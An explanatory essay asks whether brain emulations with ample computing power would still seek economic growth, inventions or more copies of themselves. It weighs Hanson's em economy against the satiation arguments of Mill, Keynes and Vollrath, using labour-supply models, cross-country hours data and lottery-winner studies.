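# Whether emulated minds with enough computing power would want growth, innovation or more copies of themselves

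## What the question asks

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has built one. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) worked out what a world full of them might look like, and he expected its economy to double in size every few weeks. For that to happen, either somebody would have to want the growth or it would have to occur whether anybody wanted it or not. Emulations would not need food, but they would need hardware, energy and cooling. The question is whether emulations with enough of all three would still have a reason to want a larger economy, new inventions or more copies of themselves.

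### Minds that run as software

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulating a brain from emulating it. A simulation gives the same outputs as the brain by any means, while an emulation must give them by running the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could write in her style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make up a plausible answer. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none. The difference matters when asking what emulated minds would want, because an emulation would have the person's own wants, for the same reasons she has them. If the diary model wrote that it longed for more copies of itself, that would be evidence about the diary.

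An emulation would start out with human wants, and it would be hard to give it different ones. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) compared making an emulation, which he then called an "upload", to moving a program onto a new kind of machine without understanding the program. Engineers need a good model of each small part of the brain and a map of how the parts connect, but they can stay ignorant of nearly everything above that level. His later book therefore allows only a limited set of tweaks. The behaviour of people who have plenty is thus evidence about what emulations would want, though no rich person has ever had the option of making a cheap copy of themselves.

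Zanichelli and colleagues found meaningful progress only in small animals. Models of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, reproduce basic behaviours. Whole-brain models of the fruit fly, whose brain has about 140,000 neurons, predict neural responses in feeding and grooming. No human emulation exists, and the largest piece of human brain anyone has mapped synapse by synapse (a synapse is the junction between two neurons) is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. In May 2026 the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimated that a human emulation was probably a few decades away.

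For economic purposes, these minds would differ from people mostly in being files. An operator can copy an emulation onto a blank machine, creating a second mind with the same memories and habits, whose life then diverges from the original's. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that such a copy, unlike a child, needs no upbringing or training, so the population can grow as fast as factories make hardware, if somebody pays for it. Copies can also be short-lived. Those that do most of the work in Hanson's book start at the beginning of a working day and end or retire at its close. Wanting more copies can therefore mean wanting descendants or just wanting extra workers for the day.

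An emulation can also run faster or slower than a human brain. Hanson expects the cost to stay roughly proportional to speed from a millionth of human speed up to a million times human speed, so the fastest mind in that range would cost about a trillion times as much per calendar year as the slowest. Slowing down saves money only up to a point. Katja Grace (2015) explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* that a mind at half speed needs half the processing but just as much memory, so below some speed memory makes up most of the cost. She reports very rough estimates of that speed, ranging from a millionth to a hundred-trillionth of human speed, with a middle value of one ten-billionth. At the middle value, a mind would experience about three seconds in a thousand calendar years.

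In the limiting case, a mind is stored in an archive and doesn't run at all. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save an archive copy at least every five minutes of subjective time, which is time as the mind experiences it. An archived mind needs memory and safekeeping but no processing. It wants and produces nothing while stored, so even a million archived copies would not add to the workforce.

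Compute (the hardware, energy and cooling needed to run a mind) is fairly easy to count in units of one mind at human speed. A thousand minds at human speed use a thousand units, and so does one mind at a thousand times human speed. A unit is large by today's standards. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate on the website for their survey, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, that a human-scale simulation needs about ten exaFLOP/s (10^19 arithmetic operations a second) and one to three petabytes of memory. Nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs, so the true figure could be much higher.

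### How much is enough

Suppose an emulated historian likes to run at human speed, which takes one unit of compute. With some spare hardware and a few archived copies of her in different places, she is reasonably safe. If "enough" means secure survival at a chosen speed, she has enough compute. But she would also like to walk around a detailed virtual Rome, which would take nine more units, so she still has an ordinary reason to want more.

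Once she has the ten units, she has everything compute can provide for her present wants. Holden Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* describes a similar situation, in which digital people who control their own surroundings are "free from material need", apart from the need for computing resources. She may or may not still want growth. That depends on whether she expects to acquire new wants, and on whether some of her present wants are for things that compute alone can't supply, such as the answer to an unsolved problem.

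"Enough" could also mean enough for everything an emulated mind might ever want. Then the answer is no, because by definition she has no reason to want more. It is also unclear whether any amount of compute would meet this definition. A finite amount would do if she has a point of satiation, beyond which more of anything adds nothing to what she wants, but not if she could always come to want another running copy.

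The middle reading, which this report calls "ample compute", is the one worth arguing about. It means that a mind has enough secure compute to keep running at the speed it chooses and to meet its present wants. Hanson instead expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its supporting utilities, which would leave little for luxuries such as a virtual Rome. If we assume ample compute, we can ask how much of the drive to grow was due to poverty.

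Even so, the definition has two awkward spots. One is copies. If the historian presently wants a thousand running copies of herself, she doesn't have ample compute until all 1,001 of them can run. Each copy shares her tastes and wants its own Rome, so the ten units become 10,010. And if what she wants is a thousand copies *of whoever she is*, each copy wants a thousand more, and no amount is ample. (If she wants a thousand in all, the trouble goes away. A good deal can hang on how a mind frames a want of this kind.)

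The other is the word "secure". Slow retirement is very cheap in Hanson's account because it needs hardly any compute, but instability in the surrounding civilisation limits how long a slow retiree can expect to live. A mind that runs at a millionth of human speed must survive a million calendar years of wars and bankruptcies for every year it experiences.

### More output, more ideas, more minds

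A larger economy, new inventions and more copies are three different things to want, and simple arithmetic connects them. Total output, everything an economy produces in a period, is the number of minds times output per mind:

Y = N × y

For small changes, the growth rates roughly add. If there are 3% more minds and each produces 2% more, total output rises by about 5%.

Imagine an economy whose only product is translated books. A thousand emulations each translate ten books a year, so output is 10,000 books a year. Suppose they want to double it.

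Emulated minds can increase their total output through copying alone. If factories build another thousand machines and a thousand minds copy themselves into them, the 2,000 minds can translate 20,000 books instead of 10,000. Nobody has discovered anything new, and each mind still has ten books' worth of output to trade.

They can also do it through invention alone. One of the thousand invents a better way to draft, the others adopt it, and each now translates twenty books a year on the same hardware. Output is again 20,000 books, but each mind has twice as much to trade.

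Running the original thousand minds at double speed would give the same total. This case is slightly confusing because output per mind per calendar year doubles, as it did with the invention, but nobody has had a new idea, and the speedup takes as much computing power as copying.

| | Minds | Books per mind per calendar year | Total books | Units of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
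| Copies alone | 2,000 | 10 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Invention alone | 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Double speed | 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 2,000 |

The copying row is based on the assumption that whatever else the minds work with doubles too. This is usually false for humans, because skilled workers take longer to produce than machines. Hanson thinks it would be much closer to true for emulations, since factories could make labour as fast as any other capital. He therefore expects their growth to depend more on added inputs and less on innovation than growth does today.

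A mind that wants a better life has a use for higher output per mind, but no obvious use for more minds. More minds may even make it worse off. Hanson warned in 1994 that a population of emulations could grow much faster than its wealth. If the number of minds triples while output doubles, output per mind falls by a third. A mind may value an invention even if it doesn't care about output, as a mathematician may value a proof. Total output in itself is a rather odd thing for an individual to want. A government has a clearer use for it, because it can tax that output to pay for an army.

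### Having a reason, and becoming common

Suppose the historian, with her ten units, does want more. Her reason may be intrinsic, meaning that she wants more for its own sake, perhaps because she likes finding things out or thinks it good that there should be more people like her. Or it may be instrumental, meaning that she wants more in order to get or keep something else. For example, she might want a larger reserve of hardware in case a neighbour turns hostile.

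Assuming that emulated minds have enough computing power removes many of their instrumental reasons to grow, since they don't need growth to secure what is already secure. It leaves their intrinsic reasons unchanged. Much of the dispute about instrumental reasons is therefore about whether the assumption holds, because a mind that stands still may not be secure while others around it grow.

Whether minds that want more will become common is also a separate question. Hanson's 1994 essay describes an emulated contract lawyer who is neutral about having more minds like herself around, and someone else offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson thinks she might well agree, provided the copy could expect to earn enough to find its life worth living. A real lawyer would have feelings about it, and he supposes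 that she would like the company and dislike the competition for work. But in the simple case, a second lawyer is created even though the first has no intrinsic or instrumental reason to want one.

Wants and numbers can also diverge across a whole population. Suppose 999 minds never copy themselves and one mind's line doubles every year. After ten years that line has 1,024 members and is the majority, although a survey at the start would have found almost nobody who wanted more copies. This is an example of selection, in which a population changes because some types multiply or gather wealth faster than others and pass on their traits.

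There are broadly three answers to the question. The first is that emulations with ample compute would stop seeking growth, innovation or more copies, because nothing they want requires more. The economist Dietrich Vollrath has objected to Hanson along these lines. The second is that they would still have reasons to continue, either because they value these things in themselves or because of what they protect. The third, roughly Hanson's position in 1994, is that competition would favour the minds that continue, whatever most of them wanted. The first two answers contradict each other about what the same minds would want. The third is compatible with either, because the economy could keep growing through a few emulations that continued even if nearly all the others were content to stop.

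## The view that minds with enough would stop growing

Long before anyone proposed emulating a brain, economists were arguing about whether people with enough would want more. The case for stopping is that a mind's wants for goods run out, or at least weaken, as it gets richer, and that it will then use any further gain to work less, so its output stays the same.

### Mill and Keynes on having enough

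Most economists before John Stuart Mill dreaded the stationary state, in which capital and population stop growing. Adam Smith assumed that ordinary people would live poorly in it. Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), thought it would be better than the England he knew. The best state for human nature, he wrote, is one in which "while no one is poor, no one desires to be richer", and nobody has reason to fear that others will push past them. He saw no reason to celebrate when people who already had more than they needed became able to buy twice as many things that gave little pleasure except as signs of wealth.

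Mill thought people in a stationary economy might keep improving their industrial methods as eagerly as before, and that the improvements would finally shorten the working day, which he doubted any machine had yet done. If the thousand emulated translators discovered how to draft twice as fast, in Mill's stationary state they would still produce 10,000 books a year but work half the hours. The invention would be useful to them even though they had no use for more output or more translators.

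He attached two conditions. A country must not fall far behind its neighbours in production, or it may lose its independence, and its people must limit births. Emulations could face both problems, since they might have hostile neighbours and could copy themselves easily.

John Maynard Keynes's *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) gives a reason why people might reach the point that Mill hoped for. Keynes predicted that living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. He divided human needs into absolute and relative ones. People feel absolute needs, such as those for food and warmth, whatever their neighbours have. They feel relative needs only because meeting those needs lifts them above their neighbours. Keynes thought that people could soon satisfy their absolute needs, although relative needs might be insatiable because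 the standard to beat rises with everyone's income.

He used "satisfy" in a fairly weak sense. Absolute needs are satisfied when "we prefer to devote our further energies to non-economic purposes". A person in this position might still accept a second overcoat if someone handed it to her, but she won't work an extra afternoon for it. Satiation in the strict sense, where more adds nothing at all, is a much stronger claim.

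An emulation with ample compute has hardly any unmet absolute needs. If Keynes was right about people, it seems unlikely to go back to work to meet them. Its remaining needs are relative, such as the wish to think faster than its neighbors.

Keynes still expected "many people with intense, unsatisfied purposiveness" to go on chasing wealth, and hoped only that everyone else would no longer feel obliged to applaud them. He also thought it would remain reasonable to pursue wealth for other people's benefit after it had stopped being reasonable to pursue it for one's own.

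### Vollrath's objection to explosive growth

Dietrich Vollrath gave a detailed modern version of the argument in his review of Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Davidson asked whether the world could see explosive growth by 2100, meaning growth in total output of at least 30% a year. At that rate, the world economy would double every two to three years, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023).

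Vollrath estimated that if AI systems could replace humans in every task, the chance of explosive growth in productivity (output per unit of labour and capital) would be about 20%, and the chance of explosive growth in output would be roughly zero. The estimates differ because of what he thinks people would do with the gains.

Some of the gains they would take as leisure. Suppose productivity rises by 30% a year and a third of this reaches wages. Real wages then grow by 10% a year and double about every seven years, so someone who starts work at 21 has four times her starting living standard at 35. Vollrath sees no reason why she couldn't retire then. If she thought that would be boring, she could work fifteen hours a week, or work one year and go backpacking in Tibet the next. If people cut back their labour and capital as fast as productivity rose, output wouldn't grow at all. (Vollrath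 sets a 30% fall in inputs against a 30% rise in productivity. A fall of 23% would be enough.)

Vollrath thinks people treat most broad types of goods as complements. They want both shoes and live concerts, for example, and very cheap shoes don't replace the concerts. When producers get much better at making one good, its price falls, buyers soon have as much of it as they want, and they move their spending to something else. Productivity growth for the whole economy is an average across goods, weighted by spending, so the good that improves fastest counts for less and less.

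Suppose everyone wants shoes and concerts in fixed proportions and at first spends equally on each. Productivity grows by 50% a year in shoes and 10% a year in concerts. In the first year, the economy can produce about 27% more of both with the same inputs. After ten years, shoes are about 4% of spending, and growth has fallen to about 11% a year. It will keep falling towards 10%, however productive shoe factories become.

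Vollrath thinks this has already happened with manufacturing. People have become very good at making refrigerators, and they respond by taking a holiday or having surgery rather than buying ten more refrigerators. He suspects rich people even seek out low productivity. A bespoke suit made from hand-spun yarn is desirable partly because it takes so much labour, and couples at a nice restaurant don't want a more efficient dinner. New kinds of product could keep spending and growth up for a while, but he expects the drag on growth to outweigh their effect eventually.

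Davidson pressed Vollrath on an economy in which robots build more robots, so that output can grow just by adding machines. Vollrath agreed that output might eventually grow this way, but said people might then choose to own fewer machines. "How many robot servants can one family use?" he asked. He summed up his position with the line "The growth rate in heaven is zero," which he credits to the economist Alex Tabarrok.

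### Davidson's replies

Davidson accepted that limited demand would make 30% growth less likely, but didn't think it ruled such growth out. The world's average income is about a sixth of the American average, so raising everyone to the American average would multiply world output by about six. Some people already live on ten to a thousand times the American average, and raising everyone to their level would multiply world output by about 60 to 6,000.

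Vollrath thought the point about poor people was good, but he noted that at 30% growth everyone would soon be rich enough for his argument to apply. At that rate, a sixfold increase takes about seven years and a 6,000-fold increase about 33. He was less impressed by the comparison with the very rich. Jeff Bezos has perhaps 60,000 times Vollrath's wealth but far fewer than 60,000 times as many refrigerators, and he reinvests most of his income.

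Davidson also suggested, and Vollrath agreed, that military rivals trying to gain on each other may spend more on weapons as weapons get cheaper, whereas spending on refrigerators falls as refrigerators get cheaper.

Vollrath's largest concession was about health. Davidson suggested that people might build enormous numbers of robots to do medical research, long after they had enough to serve them directly. Vollrath accepted that people will probably always want to be slightly healthier, and that they may want it more as the rest of life improves, since a pleasant life is worth prolonging. If so, he said, he could see people producing robots without end.

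He also left open the level at which the drag on productivity would end growth. It could be twice today's level or a thousand times that level, which might be centuries away. This concession considerably weakens his view as a claim about the near future, because the economy could grow a great deal before it stopped.

### Which steps carry over to emulations

Vollrath and Davidson were discussing humans served by AI systems. In an economy of emulations, the minds that want the goods also do the work, which strengthens some steps of Vollrath's argument and weakens others.

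The argument that leisure would slow growth is stronger if emulations are the workforce. Davidson pointed out that if machines make nearly everything, people can stop working without reducing output, and Vollrath granted this in principle. But if emulations do the work, there may be nobody to take over when they stop. For example, if a thousand emulated translators halved their hours and nobody replaced them, the supply of translation would halve.

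Slow-growing sectors would hold back growth less in an economy of emulations than in a human one. Many of the things Vollrath expects to be hard to improve, such as massages and hand-spun suits, consist largely of human time. But factories can make the hardware that provides an emulation's time. An hour of an emulated masseur's attention would cost about as much as an hour of compute, and would get cheaper whenever hardware did. A few things would still be hard to multiply, such as a first edition or an evening with a friend who refuses to be copied.

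The question about robot servants applies to emulations only if the number of minds stays the same. There may well be a limit to how many servants one family can use, but a thousand families can use a thousand times as many, and emulations can increase their number by copying themselves.

Davidson's reply about poverty doesn't apply if every emulation has ample compute, because none would need to catch up. Ample compute wouldn't end military rivalry, however, since that depends on what the neighbours have. An emulation can't get cancer, but it can still want to live longer or think more clearly, and Vollrath's concession about health seems to apply to these wants too.

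### Working less and producing more

Vollrath's leisure argument needs people to cut their hours a lot. A small model of labour supply helps to show how much. An agent chooses how many hours to work, h. It earns w for each hour and consumes what it earns, so its consumption is c = wh. Here w also stands for productivity, and c for the agent's output. The agent maximises

c^(1−θ)/(1−θ) − h^(1+φ)/(1+φ)

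The first term is the satisfaction it gets from consuming, and θ (theta) sets how quickly extra consumption loses value. With θ = 2, doubling consumption cuts the value of one more unit to a quarter. The second term is the burden of work, and φ (phi) sets how quickly an extra hour becomes more tiresome as hours increase.

The agent keeps adding hours until the last one is just worth the trouble. One more hour buys w units of consumption, each worth c^(−θ), and costs h^φ in effort. Setting these equal and putting wh in place of c gives

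h = w^((1−θ)/(θ+φ)) and c = w^((1+φ)/(θ+φ))

With θ = 2 and φ = 1, hours vary as w^(−1/3) and output as w^(2/3). If productivity rises tenfold, the agent takes part of the gain as leisure, as Vollrath expects, and works a little under half as long, but still produces about 4.6 times as much. If productivity grew by 30% a year, output would grow by about 19% a year.

A larger θ slows growth without stopping it, because the exponent on w in the formula for output is positive for any finite θ. Even at θ = 10, which means appetite falls very quickly, multiplying productivity by ten raises output by about half.

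Growth stops only if wants have a ceiling, a level beyond which more consumption adds nothing. Suppose the ceiling is five times the agent's original consumption. After reaching that ceiling, the agent uses every further gain in productivity to work shorter hours, as Mill hoped. The table starts from a 40-hour week and an output of 1.

| Productivity | Weekly hours, no ceiling | Output, no ceiling | Weekly hours, ceiling at 5 | Output, ceiling at 5 |
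|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 | 40 | 1 |
| 10 | 18.6 | 4.6 | 18.6 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 8.6 | 21.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 100 | 0.2 | 5 |

The two agents behave identically at tenfold productivity, so an observer could not tell at that point which one was about to stop. For the same reason, it is hard to settle the question by looking at people who are only moderately rich.

An agent can also keep wanting more even when there is a limit to how satisfied it can be. With θ = 2, the consumption term is −1/c, which rises from −1 when consumption is 1 to −0.01 when consumption is 100, and never exceeds zero. An agent whose consumption has grown from 1 to 100 has therefore gained 99% of the satisfaction that further consumption could ever have given it. It could reasonably be called content, but it still works four hours a week and would produce more if its productivity rose again.

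So far the agent has had to earn everything, but an emulation with ample compute might simply own what it needs, which makes the satiation view much stronger. Suppose the agent's productivity stays at 1 but it receives ten times its old earnings every year without working. This agent has no ceiling either, but it works only about 1% of its former hours, because extra consumption is worth a hundredth of what it was and an hour's work buys no more of it than before.

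Better technology would bring it back to some extent. If its productivity rises tenfold, it works about 8.5% of its original hours and produces 0.85 units, because each hour now buys ten times as much. (Somebody or something still has to produce the unearned income, and if satiated owners save part of it, the economy may grow without their working at all.)

### Working hours in rich and poor countries

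Nobody has tested people at a thousand times present productivity, but economists can compare countries whose productivity differs more than twentyfold. Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos (2016) collected household surveys from 80 countries for *How do Hours Worked Vary with Income?* They focused on 48 countries whose surveys covered the whole year and asked about actual hours in all jobs during a recent week. They counted self-employment and unpaid work on family farms, which matters in poor countries, but left out housework and child care.

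Adults in the poorest third of countries, including those without jobs, worked an average of 28.5 hours a week, compared with 22.2 in the middle third and 18.9 in the richest third. Among the few countries with data on housework and child care, people in rich countries spent less time on those too. As the United States got richer, average hours per adult also fell, from 27.7 a week in 1900 to 23.0 in 2005.

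People take some of their productivity gains as leisure, but far too little to keep output from rising. Bick and colleagues found that, across countries, hours worked fall by roughly 0.15% for each 1% rise in output per hour. In the model with θ = 2 and φ = 1, they fall by 0.33%. If the cross-country pattern held for a tenfold rise in productivity, people would work about 29% less and produce about seven times as much. Output per hour is 23.5 times higher in the richest third of countries than in the poorest third, while hours are only about a third lower.

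State pensions and higher taxes, rather than preferences, might explain why people in rich countries work fewer hours, because pensions let people stop working and taxes make work less rewarding. *Why are Average Hours Worked Lower in Richer Countries?*, by Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos, uses a model to separate the effects of taxes and income. It attributes most of the decline to people valuing leisure more as they get richer. This supports the direction of Vollrath's argument, but not a claim as strong as the one he needs.

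But within the richest countries, Bick and colleagues found that workers' hours are flat or rise with the hourly wage. Better-paid Americans, for example, work longer than worse-paid ones. If ordinary people were approaching a limit to their wants, the best paid should be the first to cut their hours. This doesn't prove that higher pay makes people work more, since people who like working may end up with higher wages.

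Keynes guessed that three hours a day would be enough to satisfy the human need for work. By 2005 or so, employed people in the richest third of countries still averaged 34.5 hours a week. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* argues that the well-off took most of the productivity gains after the 1980s, when working hours stopped falling. That would partly defend Keynes's guess, since workers who never received the gains could hardly take them as leisure. But it doesn't explain why the well-off themselves kept working.

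### Lottery winners

Winning a lottery is closer to what happens when an emulation suddenly owns ample compute, because it makes a person richer without changing her wage. Prizes are also random, so winners don't differ from losers in how much they like to work, as long as researchers account for how many tickets each person held.

Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) found in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* that winning a Swedish lottery modestly reduces earnings. They studied about 200,000 people who had played a scratch-card game or a monthly subscription lottery, or held savings accounts that paid prizes in place of interest. They compared players only within groups where chance alone decided who won how much. Almost 1,500 prizes were worth a million kronor (about $140,000) or more.

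Winners' pre-tax earnings fell almost immediately, by about 1.1% of the prize per year, and the effect lasted for more than ten years. A prize of one million kronor, about six years of a typical Swede's disposable income, cut annual earnings by about 11,000 kronor, or 5.5% of the average. Only about 2% of winners left the workforce because of a prize that size.

If people's wants had a ceiling, winners of the biggest lottery prizes should reach it first and then cut back on work much more per krona than winners of smaller prizes. Cesarini and colleagues looked for such a difference. Their estimates suggest, if anything, that each extra krona had a smaller effect on work in large prizes than in small ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The largest lump sums were five million kronor, so the study can't rule out a higher ceiling.

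Americans respond more strongly. In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023) linked tax records to state lottery winnings from 1999 to 2016. They tracked winners' earnings before and after they won, and checked the results against people who won later. For every extra $100 of wealth, households earned about $2.30 less a year, roughly twice the Swedish figure. European estimates remained clearly lower even when Golosov and colleagues used comparable measures, so no single number describes how humans change their work when they become wealthier.

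They also found that for each extra dollar of unearned income in a given year, winners earn about 50 cents less and pay about 10 cents less tax on their earnings, so they consume about 60 cents more. The lowest-earning quarter of households gave up $1.30 of annual earnings per $100 of wealth and spent most of their unearned income. The highest-earning quarter gave up $3.10 and used more of their unearned income to work less than to consume more.

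That last result is probably the best human evidence for the satiation view. It looks like what Keynes described, where people who already have a good deal prefer to spend their energies elsewhere. But it doesn't require a ceiling. In the model with θ = 2 and φ = 1, an agent with little unearned income earns 67 cents less for each extra unearned dollar it receives. With θ at about 1.35, which matches the 0.15 figure for hours across countries, it earns about 57 cents less. Both agents keep producing more as their productivity rises.

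### The saving of the very rich

The very rich come closest to having everything money can buy, and they keep accumulating wealth. *Do the Rich Save More?* (Karen Dynan, Jonathan Skinner and Stephen Zeldes, 2004) found in American household surveys that people with higher lifetime incomes save a larger share of their income. *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* (Christopher Carroll, 2000) argued that the richest households save more than they would if they were only saving to spend later. Carroll suggested that they value wealth for itself, or for the power and status it brings.

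Someone who saves most of her income may well have run out of things to buy, which is how Vollrath interprets Bezos's saving. The Foundation for American Innovation similarly argues that the comedian Jay Leno's car collection is more like savings than consumption, because he owns far more cars than he has time to drive. But even if these people have reached a limit on what they want to consume, they still want something that more wealth provides, and an emulation of one of them would presumably want it too.

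Keynes had a low opinion of this motive. He compared the purposive man to a cat owner who values his cat only for its kittens, and each litter only for the next. He thought people would come to see the love of money as a kind of illness once they no longer needed it. People are much richer now, nearly a century later, but many of the richest still seem to love money.

### Where emulations differ from rich people

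All of this evidence comes from people who have 24 hours in a day and cannot buy more. The argument about Leno's cars depends heavily on that limit. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed lives through almost three years in a calendar day, so it would have time for many more cars. It also uses a thousand times as much compute as one running at human speed. Even if it wanted nothing else, its demand for compute would keep rising for as long as it wanted to run faster.

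An emulated mind may not want to run faster than human speed. If it had no deadline and no rivals, it could live the same life at human speed, only finishing later. So evidence from humans can at most show how much a mind wants from each hour of its experience, not how many of those hours it would want to fit into a year, because no human has had to make that choice.

Older people account for much of the difference in working hours between rich and poor countries. Bick and colleagues found that people aged 55 and over worked 21.8 hours a week in the poorest third of countries and 7.6 in the richest, a gap of about 14 hours, compared with about five among younger adults. They took this as a sign that state pensions matter a great deal. An emulation would have no failing body, and nobody knows whether it would want to retire. If it didn't, its hours might fall less as it got richer than human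 hours have.

A mind that expects to live longer also needs more money before it can stop trying to get richer. At 2% interest, spending $1 a year for thirty years takes about $22, while spending it forever takes $50. Lottery winners who expect to die in thirty years can therefore stop with less than half of what an immortal mind would need, but the immortal mind still needs only a finite amount, provided its investments are safe.

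Humans, including lottery winners, have to choose between more output and more leisure. An emulation could save a copy of itself on a morning when it felt rested and eager, and run that copy for one working day as often as it liked, while the original stayed on holiday in Rome. This may not remove the trade-off, because the copy has the same tastes as the original and would probably rather be in Rome too. Whether it gets any work done depends on how the person feels on her best mornings, which averages over lottery winners don't measure.

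In the Swedish data, about 2 of every 100 people who won a million kronor stopped working because of it. Some of the rest no doubt still needed the money. Others might have kept working after a prize of any size, and emulations of those people would start out with the same inclination.

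## The view that minds with enough would still want more output and new ideas

People who keep working after a large lottery win want something the money hasn't given them, perhaps interesting problems, respect, more experiences in each year, or the means to do some good. Ample compute would not automatically give an emulation these things either. For each motive, it matters whether a mind wants the thing for its own sake and whether any amount would be enough. Even a mind with none of these motives probably wants to go on existing, and that alone might give it a reason to gather resources.

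### Curiosity and boredom

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a "solved world" in which human effort no longer has any practical purpose. Someone there might still want a new invention because she is bored, even though nobody needs one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, thinks humans value continually learning new things for its own sake. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) contrasts us with a machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine would spend some of its resources finding better ways to make paperclips. As this research yielded less, the machine would do less of it, and eventually it would repeat the best method it had found forever without getting bored. Emulated human minds with ample compute would have few practical problems left to solve, so their curiosity might fade if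 it were only a means to other things. If Yudkowsky is right that humans value learning for its own sake, they would stay curious anyway.

The first commenter on the post doubted that most people are like this. He wrote that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and that when they want something new, such as a car every year, they want it for the status. Another reader replied that these people's lives are probably more varied than they seem, and that they would find a truly static world unbearable. Both could be right about different people. An emulation of someone who enjoys her thousandth game of Mario Kart as much as her first wouldn't need new games.

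Whether curiosity has a limit depends partly on how much there is to learn. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, Peer, a man who lives as software, has written over 300 comic operas, proved new results in mathematics and spent 67 years studying the brain. He now carves table legs and has finished 162,329. Yudkowsky's *Complex Novelty* (2008) calls the passage horrifying and argues that nobody has to end up like Peer. Learning does use up fun, since you can't have the same insight twice, and a second Rubik's Cube teaches less than the first. But each thing learned also brings some previously impossible problems within reach, and larger minds can enjoy problems that smaller ones can't understand.

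Yudkowsky's example of an endless supply of things to discover is the Busy Beaver problem, which is to find the most steps a program of a given size can take before it stops. For the five smallest sizes of one simple kind of program, the answers are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. No single method can find the answer for every size, so there will always be something left to discover. He thought this was suggestive but not conclusive, and he could see why someone might not find an eternity of it exciting.

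Bostrom is less sure that the supply will last. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, he assumes that all worthwhile science is finished, or that what remains would need equipment such as a particle accelerator the size of the Milky Way. He also doesn't know whether a mind that lived for a billion years would run out of art. If it did, it could adjust its standards a little and start to care about finer distinctions. Or it could rely on pleasures that renew themselves. The 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on your 200th birthday, may be as good as one you had a century earlier. (Bostrom's count is one more than Peer's.)

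Many of the other purposes that Bostrom considers need no growth either. People could play sports or keep up their ancestors' traditions. Someone could even give a friend a purpose by pledging to be sad unless the friend climbs Everest. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* criticizes Bostrom for never asking how nonhumans would fare in such a world. Emulations have human wants, though, so most of his list should apply to them.

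Curiosity is therefore a good reason to want new ideas but a weaker reason to want more output. A mathematician needs little beyond the compute she runs on, and a reader may be happy with what others have already discovered. Curious minds need a larger economy only if discoveries keep requiring more resources, for example if the next one required a particle accelerator the size of a galaxy.

### A life that keeps getting better

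Some minds might want each year to be better than the last, because people get used to good fortune. Early studies found that, within a few years, lottery winners were not significantly happier than the average person. Yudkowsky's *Continuous Improvement* (2009) calculates how long a mind could keep offsetting this effect. If the mind wants its life to improve by 2% a year, and its quality of life grows with the cube of its brain size, its brain has to grow by about 0.66% a year, or tenfold every 350 years. There are around 10^80 atoms in the observable universe, so the mind would run out of them after about 28,000 years.

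If the mind were satisfied with adding a fixed amount to its brain every year, it could continue until the end of the universe in many versions of cosmology. Like a desire for steady percentage growth, this desire has no limit, but fixed additions require fairly few resources, while percentage growth soon becomes impossible to sustain.

The calculation also assumes that a better life takes more matter. When Yudkowsky raised the shortage of atoms, Hanson replied that he knew of no law limiting how much economic value an atom can have. If there is no such limit, a mind could want endless improvement without wanting more hardware.

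### Status

Keynes thought the wish to be above one's neighbours might be insatiable. If a thousand minds each want to be among the hundred with the most hardware, nine hundred must miss out, and doubling everyone's hardware would not change that. But any one of them can reach the top hundred by growing faster than the others, so each has a reason to seek growth that does nothing for the group as a whole.

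People want status partly for its own sake and partly for what it brings, such as friends and influence. In either case, the top-ranked mind already has as much status as it can get, and needs to grow further only if another mind is catching up.

Emulations might instead admire each other for poems or chess, which would seem to reduce the demand for more hardware, though I doubt it would eliminate that demand.

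Astral Codex Ten's review points out that if athletes had robot bodies, the richest would buy the best body and win. An emulated chess player who could afford to think a thousand times faster than her opponent would have a similar advantage, unless the rules fixed everyone's speed.

### Running faster

How much compute is enough depends on how fast a mind wants to run. At ten times human speed, the historian would need about a hundred units for her virtual Rome instead of ten, because the city would have to run ten times faster too. Karnofsky thinks digital people might run thousands or even millions of times faster than we do. At a million times human speed, she would need ten million units for the same walk around the city.

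Most reasons for wanting speed are instrumental. If an emulated mind's friends run ten times faster than she does, she has to speed up to hold a conversation with them. She may also face dangers whose risk depends on calendar time. Suppose that each calendar year brings a 1% chance of a war that destroys her, whatever she does. She can then expect about a hundred more calendar years, which she would experience as a hundred years at human speed or 100,000 years at a thousand times human speed. If she wants a long life, she has a reason to run as fast as she can afford to, up to the limit of the hardware.

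This reason is weaker in a safe world. If an emulated mind has a fixed stock of energy rather than a yearly supply, running faster uses it up sooner, and the mind gets about the same amount of life in total.

### Moral aims

Keynes saw nothing unreasonable in seeking wealth to help others, but many such aims can be fully achieved. If every emulation has ample compute, none of them will be poor. Caspar Oesterheld, summarizing Hanson's predictions in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, writes that emulations may have less need for alms, schools and hospitals, the classic targets of charity.

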